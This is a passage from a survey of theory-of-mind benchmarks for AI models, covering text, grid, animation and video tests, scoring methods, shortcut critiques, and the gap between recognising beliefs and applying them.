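To find hard stories, the program uses A* search, a standard method for finding a path through a very large set of options. It builds each story a few actions at a time, first extending the partial stories with the lowest value of f(s) = g(s) + h(s). Here g(s) is the target model's accuracy on questions about the partial story s, and h(s) is 0.1 times the share of 50 random continuations that would break the user's conditions, such as having exactly three characters. If the model is 40% accurate on a partial story and half of the story's continuations meet the conditions, f(s) is 0.45. The program extends that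 story before one on which the model is 60% accurate, even if all of the second story's continuations meet the conditions. The search lowered accuracy by only two percentage points more than generating many stories and keeping the hardest.

In one story that the search found, David and Sarah enter a study. Sarah puts a prototype model in a metal filing cabinet, and David leaves. Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet. It also answered that Sarah would look there, although she had stayed in the room and seen Mark move the prototype. The model seems to have learned this mistake from Sally-Anne stories, in which the person who put the object away is usually wrong about where it is.

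Sclar and colleagues report accuracy as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each figure is the model's worst result across 18 combinations of allowed actions, on stories chosen because that model did badly on them. In a broader sample of questions from the stories found for each model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Many of the errors also had little to do with reasoning about minds. GPT-4o scored 58% on questions whose answer depended on which character they were about, but only 37% on questions that every character would answer the same way. It often lost track of the objects, which a reader has to follow before working out what the characters believe.

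### Scoring several answers together

Le and colleagues introduced all-or-nothing scoring of whole stories in ToMi and called it "story accuracy". BigToM gives credit for a false-belief item only if the model also gets the matching true-belief item right.

A model can never score higher on whole sets of questions than on the hardest question in each set, but the drop in score from single questions to whole sets also shows how the model fails. For example, a test might have ten stories, each with one version where Sally sees the marble move and another where she does not. A model that always names the marble's first location gets 10 of the 20 questions right (50%) but none of the ten pairs, because it gives the same answer to two versions that have different correct answers.

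GPT-4's results on BigToM's backward questions follow a similar pattern. Given no examples and no statement of the person's initial belief, it answered 86% of true-belief items and 53% of false-belief items correctly, and got both items right in 40% of pairs. It therefore got at least one item right in 99% of pairs (86 + 53 − 40) and exactly one right in 59%. Each item has two options and the correct answer changes within a pair, so in that 59% GPT-4 gave the same answer whatever the person did.

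On FANToM, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right belief 73% of the time. It correctly listed who could answer the factual question 38% of the time, and who knew a given piece of information 36% of the time. It answered every question correctly, including the yes-or-no questions, in 12% of sets. If errors on the belief and list questions were independent, it would get all three of these right in roughly 10% of sets (0.73 × 0.38 × 0.36). GPT-4's success on one kind of question therefore did little to predict its success on the others, which is evidence against a stable grasp of who heard what.

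People's mistakes, by contrast, were concentrated in a few difficult sets. They scored 94%, 91% and 91% on the same three kinds of question, and answered every question correctly in 87.5% of sets. If their errors had been unrelated, that last figure would have been about 77%. This human baseline is small, though, with 11 students answering 32 sets in total.

Joint scoring also magnifies mistakes in the benchmark. If 2% of the answers in a key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would still fail about 11% of six-question sets. A low joint score is therefore much more informative when people have taken the same test and been scored by the same rule.

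### The dispute over shortcuts and contamination

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. In one, a guest called Jill opens a fridge and sees a can labelled "tuna" that contains sardines, and the model must say what Jill thinks is in the can. According to *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), models passed more than 70% of the tasks, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. The result attracted a great deal of attention because nobody had trained the models for this ability.

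Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to tasks of this kind. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she cannot see inside, she should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. The model seemed to have learnt that people in such stories believe the label.

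Natalie Shapira and colleagues then ran a larger stress test, using a set of altered false-belief tasks with 183 hand-written items. They concluded that models rely on shortcuts and chance correlations in the text, and compared them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioner.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that the failures with transparent containers occur because the model doesn't realise that people can see through them, not because it reasons wrongly about belief. When they added a sentence saying that the person can see through the container, GPT-4 made fewer of these errors. This helps to locate the mistake, but a person would not need the extra sentence. Working out what someone can see is also one of the seven abilities in ATOMS, so a model that fails at it is still failing at part of theory of mind.

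Another defence of Kosinski's result is that a few failed items do not establish a failure rate. A critic who tries many alterations and publishes the ones that work has shown that failures exist, but not how common they are. Even a small sample can be informative if it is random. If a model failed all eight altered stories drawn at random from a well-defined collection, that would be good evidence that it fails more than two-thirds of the collection. But critics write their alterations to expose a weakness. ExploreToM's search also selects for failure, so the 9% score does not estimate how well GPT-4o handles ordinary stories.

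Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Kosinski's average describes performance on familiar tasks, which is useful to someone whose own tasks resemble them. The failures Ullman found count against the claim that the model was reasoning about Sam's mind, since a person who understood the original story would also understand the version with a transparent bag.

Contamination further complicates the argument, because a model may have seen the classic tasks and their answers during training. A shortcut can work even on an unpublished story, so changing the names in an old story may prevent recall but leave the shortcut intact.

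Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 80,000 questions and answers about ExploreToM stories. Its ToMi score rose from 68% to 95% and its Hi-ToM score from 30% to 59%, although the training set came from neither benchmark. Its joint score on FANToM stayed below 1%. Sclar and colleagues think the length of FANToM's conversations may explain this, because the training stories were short. A high ToMi score therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on similar stories has learnt to reason about beliefs or to handle short stories about moving objects.

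### Checking for patterns that only a machine would use

*Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025, Findings of the ACL) surveys how 16 recent studies checked their tests. Almost all of them looked for problems that a person would notice, such as an incoherent story. Fewer than half looked for patterns that only a machine might exploit, a check that Soubki and Rambow call machine validation. All the studies that reported models performing better than people had left this check out.

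One way to check a benchmark is to train a small, old language model on part of it and test the model on the rest. Such a model is unlikely to have much theory of mind, so a very high score suggests that the items share a simple pattern. Soubki and Rambow did this with three models of between 110 and 250 million parameters. On BigToM the models averaged 97% when the story did not state the person's initial belief and 93% when it did. They also scored almost perfectly on SimpleToM, which tests applying beliefs as well as recognising them. On FANToM they scored only 66% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on two-option ones.

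Soubki and Rambow conclude that the datasets with high scores are easier than the others, probably because of accidental patterns in the text. The evidence that they are easier is strong, but the explanation is less certain, because a small model with thousands of practice items can learn a pattern that a large model without that practice never uses. The pattern may also be legitimate. BigToM's forward stories, for example, contain a sentence stating whether Noor saw the swap. A small model can answer easily by learning to look for that sentence, but any competent reader would rely on it too.

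### How much room is left

Models have hardly any room left to improve on BigToM. The table gives the best scores Soubki and Rambow collected, except for ToMi, where it gives the score of Sclar and colleagues' trained model.

| Benchmark | People | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Not given | 95% (after training on ExploreToM stories) |
| BigToM | 86% | 85%; 90% with worked examples in the prompt |
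| ExploreToM | Not given | 74% |
| Hi-ToM | Not given | 59% |
| OpenToM | 92% | 53%; 73% after training on the benchmark |
| FANToM, all questions in a set | 87.5% | 27%; 54% after training on the benchmark |

BigToM had little useful room left for improvement by 2023, since the remaining errors fall mostly on backward questions that people also get wrong. ToMi is also close to that point, at least for models trained on similar stories. Scores on the other four left plenty of room for improvement, but they come from models of 2023 and 2024, which are several generations old, so they don't show the limits of current AI. Models that reason at length before answering can write out who is in the room after every sentence, so scores on the template stories have probably risen the most.

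*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) still describes performance on Hi-ToM as falling with each order of belief, which suggests that its fourth-order questions are not yet trivial. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research as showing that models often match or beat people on story tasks but fail on slightly modified versions. They study models through economic games instead.

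### What a written story supplies for free

Even when a story has no accidental patterns, its writer has already chosen the relevant events and usually states who saw them, so the reader doesn't have to work these out. Kim and colleagues give the example of a narrator who reports that Carlos did not see an apple move "so he does not know currently where the apple is". A model can say what Carlos knows by repeating this sentence. BigToM leaves that conclusion to the model but still states whether Noor saw the swap. In ExploreToM, a sentence about someone watching in secret can even specify that the person saw "only this action".

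Sclar and colleagues had a language model rewrite their bare lists of actions as natural prose, and accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. They attribute much of the rise to the rewriting, which sometimes made the characters' mental states more explicit. They use the prose only for training, because the rewriting can also introduce ambiguities and invented details.

Conversations contain fewer explicit clues, since nobody in FANToM says what Kailey doesn't know. But the characters do say when they leave and return, because the prompts required it. A model can therefore find what Kailey missed by looking between those two remarks. This is harder when the relevant part is within a longer conversation. When Kim and colleagues supplied the full conversation instead of the part around the absence, GPT-4's score on complete sets fell from 12% to under 5%.

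Most of the difficulty in these tests seems to come from deciding who perceived what. Chen and colleagues describe SimToM, a method that has the model first pick out the events a character knows about and then answer from those events alone. If models did the first step perfectly, which in a story only requires finding the right sentences, they could nearly solve ToMi and BigToM.

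## Benchmarks that use grids, animation, images and video

A system that gets only pictures has to use positions, doors and lines of sight to work out who could have perceived what. Researchers began with grids, where they can calculate exactly what each character can see. They then moved to animated shapes, simulated homes and recordings of people, which are closer to everyday life but make it harder to be sure what a character saw.

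### Predicting an agent in a grid

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simple computer-controlled agents in a test that used no language. Each agent moved around a small grid with walls and coloured objects, and different agents preferred different objects. ToMnet received some of an agent's past runs and the beginning of a new run in an unfamiliar grid. It then output probabilities for the agent's next move (up, down, left, right or stay), the object it would end up taking, and the squares it would pass through.

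The network has three parts. The first summarises the agent's past runs, which reveal its preferences and how far it can see. The second summarises the current run so far, and the third uses both summaries to make a prediction. In the false-belief experiments, ToMnet was trained on 40 agents and tested on 40 others, so it couldn't succeed by memorising individuals.

For their version of the Sally-Anne task, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that could see only the five-by-five square of cells centred on themselves. An agent that prefers the blue object sees it, but has to walk to a star before coming back for it. When the agent reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap positions. The agent sees the swap only if the blue object's old location is within two cells of the star. ToMnet sees the whole grid whether or not the agent sees the swap.

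The score depends on whether ToMnet's predictions change in the same way as the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent turns back towards the blue object with a probability of 0.8 when nothing has moved, and 0.2 after a swap it saw. The relative fall is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75%. After a swap it missed, the probability stays at 0.8, so the fall is zero. Rabinowitz and colleagues calculated this fall for the real agents and for ToMnet's predictions at each distance. A network that based its predictions on the true layout would predict a large fall at every distance. ToMnet predicted a large fall for nearby swaps and little change for distant ones, although it wrongly predicted some fall for swaps just out of sight.

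ToMnet produced the same pattern even when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that an implicit grasp of false belief can arise just from watching competent agents that see only part of their world. But ToMnet may have learned only that things outside an agent's view have little effect on the agent's next move, which was true during training and would also lead it to disregard a distant swap. The behaviour alone doesn't show which it learned.

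To address belief more directly in a later experiment, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would hold more false beliefs. But this method needs many true reports of the agents' beliefs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that anyone could collect enough from people.

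A 2023 pilot by Ma and colleagues returned to grids, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten tasks of 100 items each. According to *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the pilot showed that a simple grid can support tests of all seven kinds of mental state in ATOMS. The pilot is now mainly of historical interest, since both models are long out of date and received the grid as text.

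### Measuring surprise

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists often show them an event and measure how surprised they seem. Two benchmarks from 2021, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) and AGENT, apply this method to machines using short animations. BIB shows simple shapes moving around a flat scene, while AGENT shows three-dimensional figures that must get past obstacles.

In a typical item, the system first watches several films in which a shape goes to the same one of two objects each time. The objects then swap places. In one ending, the shape goes to its usual object in the new location. In the other, it goes to the usual location and reaches the other object. A system that understands the shape's preference should rate the second ending as more surprising. A system that only predicts a repeat of the earlier movements will rate the first ending as more surprising, because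 the second follows the familiar path.

Benchmarks often measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. If the system gave the expected ending a probability of 0.8 and the other ending 0.1, its surprise is 0.3 bits for the first and 3.3 bits for the second. The system passes the item if its surprise is higher for the surprising film, so guessing scores 50%.

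In this format, models can't pick up clues from the wording of questions and answers. It also allows a direct comparison with infants, and the deep-learning models tested in the BIB paper did not show the infants' pattern. However, the range of content is narrow. BIB and AGENT mostly test goals, preferences and whether an agent takes an efficient route, and neither is built around false belief. A 2024 benchmark from a team that shares members with BIB's added belief to the animated format.

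### Films of simulated homes

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses videos of a person looking for everyday objects in a simulated apartment. It has 600 questions, each with two options, and 134 videos, which average 1,462 frames and 36 actions. Each video comes with a written description of the rooms and the person's actions. In one item, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table without picking it up. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. The model must say whether she is more likely to be looking for a cupcake or a wine glass. The answer is the cupcake, because she could already have taken the glass.

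People answered 93% of a sample of 120 questions correctly. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 44%, which is worse than guessing. In some questions, a person who wants a cupcake is about to open a cabinet that doesn't contain one. She presumably thinks there is a cupcake inside, but GPT-4V gave that answer only 13% of the time and otherwise answered according to what the cabinet contained. In other questions, a person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. GPT-4V inferred the right goal in 4% of these, apparently because it assumed that the person wanted something in the container.

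Jin and colleagues did much better with BIP-ALM, which infers mental states from actions, an approach known as inverse planning. For each possible combination of goal and belief, the method estimates how likely the person would be to act as she did, and chooses the combination that makes her actions most likely. In symbols, P(H | actions) is proportional to P(H) multiplied by the probability of each action given H, where H is a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief.

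BIP-ALM infers a person's goal by using a small language model to estimate how likely the person's actions would be under each possible goal. For example, someone might open a fridge full of apples and close it without taking anything. If a person who wants an apple would do this 5% of the time, and a person who wants wine would do it 90% of the time, then this person is 18 times as likely to want wine as an apple, assuming both goals were equally likely beforehand. The best version of BIP-ALM scored 76.7%.

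Each film in MMToM-QA follows one person. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) has 225 interactions between two people in the same kind of simulated home, and 900 three-option questions about them. In one item, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a cabinet, but the film shows that the magazine isn't there. If Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, she was trying to hinder him.

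The "if" is necessary because the same events have several explanations. Jessica could also be a helpful person who was wrong about the cabinet. Shi and colleagues therefore build each question around three things: what someone believes about the world, whether she wants to help or hinder, and what she thinks the other person wants. The question states or implies two of these and asks for the third. This makes the answers much easier to defend, but it also reveals to the model which facts about the person's mind matter.

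People scored 93.5% on MuMA-ToM, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%. Averages can hide large differences between question types. One version of LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, scored 93.6% on questions about what someone believed but 37.2% on questions about whether someone was helping or hindering, where guessing scores 33%. According to Shi and colleagues, most models could infer a person's belief when told she was helping, but struggled when told she was hindering. A model that treats every speaker as sincere would show the same pattern.

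### The same questions with and without the film

A low score on a film benchmark is hard to interpret by itself, because the film, the text and the question could each be the source of the difficulty. Researchers can separate these sources by giving the same people or models the same items in different forms, as Jin and colleagues did with MMToM-QA and Li and colleagues did with GridToM.

GridToM has 1,296 films of about 40 frames, each paired with a text. The films show an overhead view of a grid with three rooms and two agents. An agent can't perceive anything on the other side of a closed door. The stories come in pairs, one in which an agent can see a change and ends up with a true belief, and one in which a door blocks its view and its belief becomes false. The researchers therefore control whether the agent sees the change. Li and colleagues think MMToM-QA leaves this open, because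 nobody can tell from its films alone whether the person really saw, for instance, a plate that she walked past.

The table shows the percentages for each form of input. Its GridToM scores count a pair as correct only if both stories are answered correctly, so two independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time.

| Benchmark | Who answered | Film and text | Text alone | Film alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
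| MMToM-QA | People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| MMToM-QA | GPT-4V (GPT-4 for text alone) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| MMToM-QA | BIP-ALM, best version with film and text | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| GridToM, first-order pairs | People | 99.8 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| GridToM, first-order pairs | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| GridToM, second-order pairs | People | 99.8 | 96.3 | 81.0 |
| GridToM, second-order pairs | GPT-4o | 5.3 | 39.9 | 3.4 |

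People score 24 points lower on MMToM-QA when they have only the video, because the text lists the contents of closed cabinets, which the video often can't show. A model's drop on video alone is therefore evidence of poor vision only to the extent that it exceeds the human drop. BIP-ALM's score drops by about 16 points, less than people's. GPT-4V's score doesn't drop, because it was already below chance.

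Film and text also help people with different questions, which the human average doesn't show. On the classic false-belief questions, people scored 95.8% from the text alone, 64.3% from the film alone and 96.7% from both. Because the film added so little to the text, these questions are a poor test of whether a system can use video. The film helped more with questions about a person who passes a container early on and never goes back to check it. People got 81.3% of these right from the text alone, 86.4% from the film alone and 100% from both.

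When people saw only the video in GridToM, they lost accuracy only on the true-belief stories, where they scored 84.6%, compared with 99.8% on the false-belief ones. Li and colleagues explain that some participants doubted that an agent could see so much through an open doorway. The participants had been told the rules about doors, but apparently relied on their everyday sense of what a person can see. Researchers can calculate exactly what an agent in a grid perceives, but viewers may not find the rules natural.

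GPT-4o's results on GridToM show why the pairs matter. With both film and text, it answered 100% of the first-order false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. It answered almost every question as if the story involved a false belief, much as it did with Sarah and the filing cabinet in ExploreToM, and the false-belief score alone would have hidden this. With the film alone, it got 69.6% of true-belief and 30.4% of false-belief questions right, but it got both right in only 5.6% of pairs. It often gave the same answer to both versions, as GPT-4 did on BigToM's backward questions.

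For the second-order questions, adding the film to the text reduced GPT-4o's score on pairs from 39.9% to 5.3%. The model still had all the text, so it must have handled the text worse when the film was added. People did slightly better with both.

Many of these models received only still frames from each film. Li and colleagues gave them seven, and Jin and colleagues gave them a few sampled evenly from films that average more than a thousand frames. If the crucial moment fell between two sampled frames, the models could not recover it by reasoning. People watched the whole film, so part of the gap between people and models may come from the sampling.

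### Failures of seeing and failures of inferring

A system can fail on a film because it misperceives what happened or because it draws the wrong conclusion about someone's mind. Replacing the film with an accurate written account of the events shows how much of the failure is due to misperception. If the system perceives the relevant events correctly with probability s, answers correctly with probability i when it does, and guesses correctly with probability g when it doesn't, its overall score is s × i + (1 − s) × g. If s is 0.6, i is 0.9 and g is one third, it scores 67%, and the written account would raise this to 90%. If i is only 0.5, the account would raise the score from 43% to 50%.

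Shi and colleagues ran this test on MuMA-ToM. GPT-4o scored 50.6% when it had to interpret the film and 53.2% when the researchers gave it the true actions. The small difference suggests that most of its errors came from inference. The same model reached 76.6% as part of LIMP, a version of inverse planning for two people that Shi and colleagues developed. LIMP asks GPT-4o how likely each action or remark would be if the person had a given goal and belief, then uses those likelihoods to infer the goal and belief outside the model. Without the inverse planning, LIMP scored 55.3%. GPT-4o was evidently much better at predicting behaviour from a person's goals and beliefs than at inferring those goals and beliefs from behaviour.

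The text-only results also suggest that poor vision doesn't explain these errors. GPT-4 answered 12% of MMToM-QA's false-belief questions correctly from the text alone, about the same as GPT-4V did with the video.

Improving vision alone would have done little for GPT-4o, but it might do a lot for a system that already reasons well. In MuMA-ToM, a hand often hides the object that it picks up, and the model that described the videos for LIMP then produced only "grabs some object". Its descriptions of actions were 54.4% accurate, and accuracy rose to 86.6% when LIMP used the accompanying text to fill the gaps. LIMP couldn't correct invented events this way. If someone opened and closed a fridge and the description included her taking something out, LIMP tried to explain an action that had never happened.

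Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two smaller models to see whether it contained information about beliefs. Some of the classifiers could distinguish correct from incorrect statements about what an agent believed. The researchers then shifted the activity in the direction the classifiers had identified. For one of the models, a version of LLaVA made for video, this raised the score on first-order pairs from 0.8% to 22.0% with film and text, and from 0.4% to 16.4% with film alone.

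This suggests that the model contained useful information that its answers didn't reflect, which would be a third kind of failure. But the steered model still scored below the 25% expected from independent guesses, so steering may have done little more than reduce its tendency to give the same answer to both stories.

### A score of 98.5% without watching

By 2026 the best published scores on both household benchmarks were higher than the human scores. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) report that UserHarness, a program that wraps around a language model, scored 98.5% on MMToM-QA and 95.9% on MuMA-ToM, compared with 93.0% and 93.5% for people. UserHarness records the true state of the world, what each person has observed, and what each person therefore believes and wants. Fixed rules update the record after every event. For example, a message changes the beliefs of only the people who hear it. The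 program then picks the answer option that fits the record. Le and colleagues' program kept a similar record to write the ToMi stories, and UserHarness in effect reconstructs such a record from the finished text.

These scores don't measure video understanding, because Qian and colleagues used text-only versions of every benchmark. They present this as a handicap that their method overcame. The fair comparison on MMToM-QA is therefore with people who had only the text, who scored 82.5%. The method beat them by 16 points on the same information. It may reason better than people do, or it may use regularities in how a program generated the items.

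The evidence favours the explanation based on regularities. When Qian and colleagues removed the language model and left only hand-written rules, the program still scored 91.3% on MMToM-QA and 93.7% on MuMA-ToM. They had refined the rules by looking at the test questions, though not at the answers. The rules alone also answered every ToMi question correctly and 86% of those in Hi-ToM, but only 7% of those in BigToM, whose stories come from a language model and don't follow fixed sentence patterns. Qian and colleagues warn that some benchmarks may overestimate theory of mind because rules like these can solve them. Soubki and Rambow's machine validation would have exposed this kind of problem earlier.

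GPT-5.4, a leading model of early 2026, scored 48.7% on the text version of MMToM-QA and 75.7% on MuMA-ToM when it answered directly. Its MMToM-QA score is no better than GPT-4's in 2024. That score may understate what the model can do, since Qian and colleagues counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, but it is far below the record of 98.5%. A model combined with a set of rules suited to the benchmark achieved that record, so it doesn't measure the ability of the model alone.

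Shi and colleagues divided the information in MuMA-ToM so that neither the film nor the text would be enough on its own. If 95.9% is possible from text alone, then either a written account replaced the film or many items didn't need it. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, the highest scores from a method that does use visual input are 83.0% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMA-ToM. Both come from AutoToM, another inverse-planning method, running on GPT-4o. They are at least ten points below the human scores, but GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the gap could be much smaller for current models that process the films.

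### Recordings of games and everyday life

SoMi-ToM, the Minecraft benchmark introduced earlier, comes from live play among three AI agents, Jack, Jane and John, that have to make something together, such as a boat. In 15 of the 35 sessions, Jane secretly tries to delay the others. Fan and colleagues then put 1,225 three-option questions to models that took no part in the play.

Most of the questions (1,050) put the model in the place of one agent partway through a session. It gets screenshots from that agent's point of view, the conversation so far, and messages from the game about whether the agent's actions succeeded. It must say what materials or tools an agent has. People scored 90.0% on these questions. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 59.5% when told to reason step by step and 35.6% without that instruction. The other 175 questions follow a complete, subtitled film of the session and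 ask what the group was trying to make or who did what. People scored 93.3% on these and GPT-4o scored 82.9%.

The questions don't support reading the larger gap as a sign that models are especially bad at taking another agent's perspective. "What materials or tools do you believe Jack currently has?" mentions belief, but the answer key comes from the game's record of what Jack is carrying, which makes it a zero-order question. The errors that Fan and colleagues describe fit this interpretation. Models failed to account for the four planks used to make a crafting table, or counted three logs for an agent who set out to collect three when the game reported two.

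Distinguishing a plan from its outcome has something to do with minds, unlike subtracting planks. Only the 35 questions about the group's goal are clearly about a mental state, and two models got all of them right under at least one form of prompting. None of the question templates asks whether Jane is obstructing the others, which would have been a better use of the recordings.

*EgoToM* (2025) uses video from cameras that people wore in everyday life instead of simulation. The video shows roughly what the wearer saw, and the model answers multiple-choice questions about the wearer's goal, belief or next action. Using a worn camera partly addresses Li and colleagues' objection to household films, because anything outside the frame was probably outside the wearer's view too. But the video doesn't show which visible things the wearer noticed. It also doesn't show the wearer's face, so the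 model has to rely on hands, movement and surroundings.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, report that performance on benchmarks such as EgoToM drops significantly when models have only the video, and that models did best on the questions about goals. The second finding is unsurprising, because a person's goal is often visible in what she is doing, while a belief that differs from reality may not show until she acts on it. Questions about the next action are scored against what the camera wearer did in the rest of the recording, so a sensible prediction can be marked wrong.

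ToM-SSI adds more people, with group scenes in which some characters cooperate while others obstruct them. The model has to track several people's beliefs separately, and Bortoletto and colleagues found that models performed poorly, especially on these mixed scenes. MoMentS uses short films and, according to Cuzzolin, has over 2,300 questions in seven categories, so it covers far more than belief. Models generally did better on it with the visuals than without, but the gain was limited because much of a film's meaning is in the dialogue. Meeting-ToM applies the same approach to meetings, where dialogue is likely to matter even more.

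Actors and directors make feelings and intentions clear to an audience, so a model could do well on short films by recognising film conventions. Recordings of everyday life avoid this problem because the people in them have no reason to make their thoughts clear. However, the answers are less certain than in simulations, where a programmer can look up an agent's goal, because nobody can check what a real person was thinking.

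The human baseline matters more in such cases. *AffToM* (2026), which tests reasoning about feelings in videos of several people, reports that five graduate students answered 222 of 250 questions correctly, or 88.8%. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 93%. Only one student answered each question, so a wrong answer could be the student's mistake or the result of an ambiguous question. All five students also answered a separate set of 30 questions, and no two of them disagreed on more than three. Agreement of at least 90% suggests that the questions are mostly clear, but also that a model scoring in the low nineties might already be doing as well as the answer key allows.

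## From answering questions to acting on what others believe

Someone who realises that a friend is mistaken can act on that, for instance by warning her. A language model may correctly report that a person is mistaken but then act as if the person knew the truth, a failure that questions about beliefs can't detect.

Researchers have named this difference in two ways and draw the line in different places. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, distinguish explicit theory of mind (recognising a mental state) from applied theory of mind (using it to predict or judge what the person does). Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting others correctly) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to them). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference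 between literal and functional theory of mind a "knowing-doing gap".

The table applies both sets of terms to one scene, in which Mary is about to buy a can of crisps and doesn't know that they are mouldy.

| What the system must do | Example | Saxena and colleagues | Riemer and colleagues | Role of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a mental state | Does Mary know about the mould? | Explicit | Literal | Passive perceiver |
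| Predict behaviour | What will Mary do next? | Applied | Literal | Passive perceiver |
| Choose one action | You are standing next to Mary. What should you do? | Not covered | Functional, with a single choice | Passive perceiver |
| Act over several turns | You can talk to Mary and see how she responds | Not covered | Functional | Active interactor |

The tested system is an active interactor only in the last row. A model asked to choose one action may answer "warn her", but Mary never hears the warning, and the test ends whichever action the model chooses.

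### Predicting what someone will do

The mouldy crisps come from SimpleToM, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks an important piece of information. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the reader has to know, for instance, that nobody can look inside a sealed can. In the crisps story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three two-option questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable? The correct answers are that she is unaware, she will pay, and paying was reasonable.

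Saxena and colleagues define the explicit-to-applied gap of a model M on a benchmark B as acc(M, B_E) − acc(M, B_A), where B_E contains the questions about mental states, B_A contains the questions that require using them, and acc is the share that the model answers correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised the mental state in 99.4% of stories but predicted the behaviour in only 28.9%, a gap of 70.5 percentage points. It scored 26.2% on the questions about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Its average over all three kinds of question is 51.5%, which looks like guessing but is far from its score on each kind.

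Guessing would score 50% on behaviour, so Llama's 28.9% reflects a systematic bias toward the wrong option. It usually predicted that people would act on information even though it had just answered that they lacked it. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they point to the actual location of Sally's marble, but they don't first explain that Sally didn't see it moved.

Saxena and colleagues corrected much of this by placing the awareness question and the model's own answer before the behaviour question. Llama's behaviour score rose from 28.9% to 63.2%, which roughly halves the gap. This reminder contained nothing the model hadn't already inferred, so the original failure came partly from not using what it could infer. The reminder helped much less with judging whether the behaviour was reasonable, where Llama reached only 34.0%. Replacing the reminder with an answered example raised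 the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the reasonableness score to 14.0%.

*SimpleToM* (2024) reports a "jarring gap" even in the frontier models of the time. According to Saxena and colleagues, those models scored above 95% on awareness, below 50% on behaviour and below 25% on reasonableness. A reminder raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 82.8%.

These results probably overstate how well the models recognise mental states. The main character lacks the information in every SimpleToM story, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. Adding matched stories in which the character does know, such as one where the crisps are in a clear jar, would show how much of the 99.4% reflects reasoning about Mary. The lack of such stories may also explain why the small models that Soubki and Rambow trained on SimpleToM scored almost perfectly.

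Predicting behaviour cannot be the difficulty in itself either, because "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a question about behaviour, and models do well on it in familiar stories. SimpleToM's stories are less standardised, and predicting what Mary will do also requires some knowledge of how people shop. *SimpleToM* found that scores varied greatly with the type of situation, which suggests that this kind of everyday knowledge matters.

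### Smaller gaps on other benchmarks

Saxena and colleagues measured the gap on two more benchmarks, OpenToM and DynToM. The table gives explicit accuracy minus applied accuracy, in percentage points. For SimpleToM, applied accuracy combines the behaviour and reasonableness questions, so Llama's gap is slightly larger than the 70.5 points above.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
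|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 83.4 − 62.4 = 21.0 | 99.4 − 27.5 = 71.9 | 100.0 − 36.4 = 63.6 |
| OpenToM | 46.5 − 38.0 = 8.5 | 46.1 − 40.9 = 5.2 | 35.1 − 35.9 = −0.8 |
| DynToM | 30.5 − 37.8 = −7.3 | 29.6 − 15.9 = 13.7 | 16.6 − 11.7 = 4.9 |

The gap is small on OpenToM and reversed for Qwen on DynToM. This is weak evidence against a general gap, because "applied" means something different on each benchmark. In one OpenToM story, Amir likes scarves and watches Diego move one from a basket to a donation bin. The explicit question is how Amir feels about the move, and the applied question is how full he thinks the basket is now. The applied question takes an extra step of inference, but it isn't about anything Amir will do.

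DynToM follows two people through five scenes as their mental states change. In one example, Henry, a hotel employee, suspects some guests in the lobby, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later uncovers thefts by a staff member. The explicit question is what Henry believes in the first scene, and the applied question is how his belief changes across the five scenes. Someone could answer the applied question by listing his beliefs in order, without using any of them to predict or judge an action.

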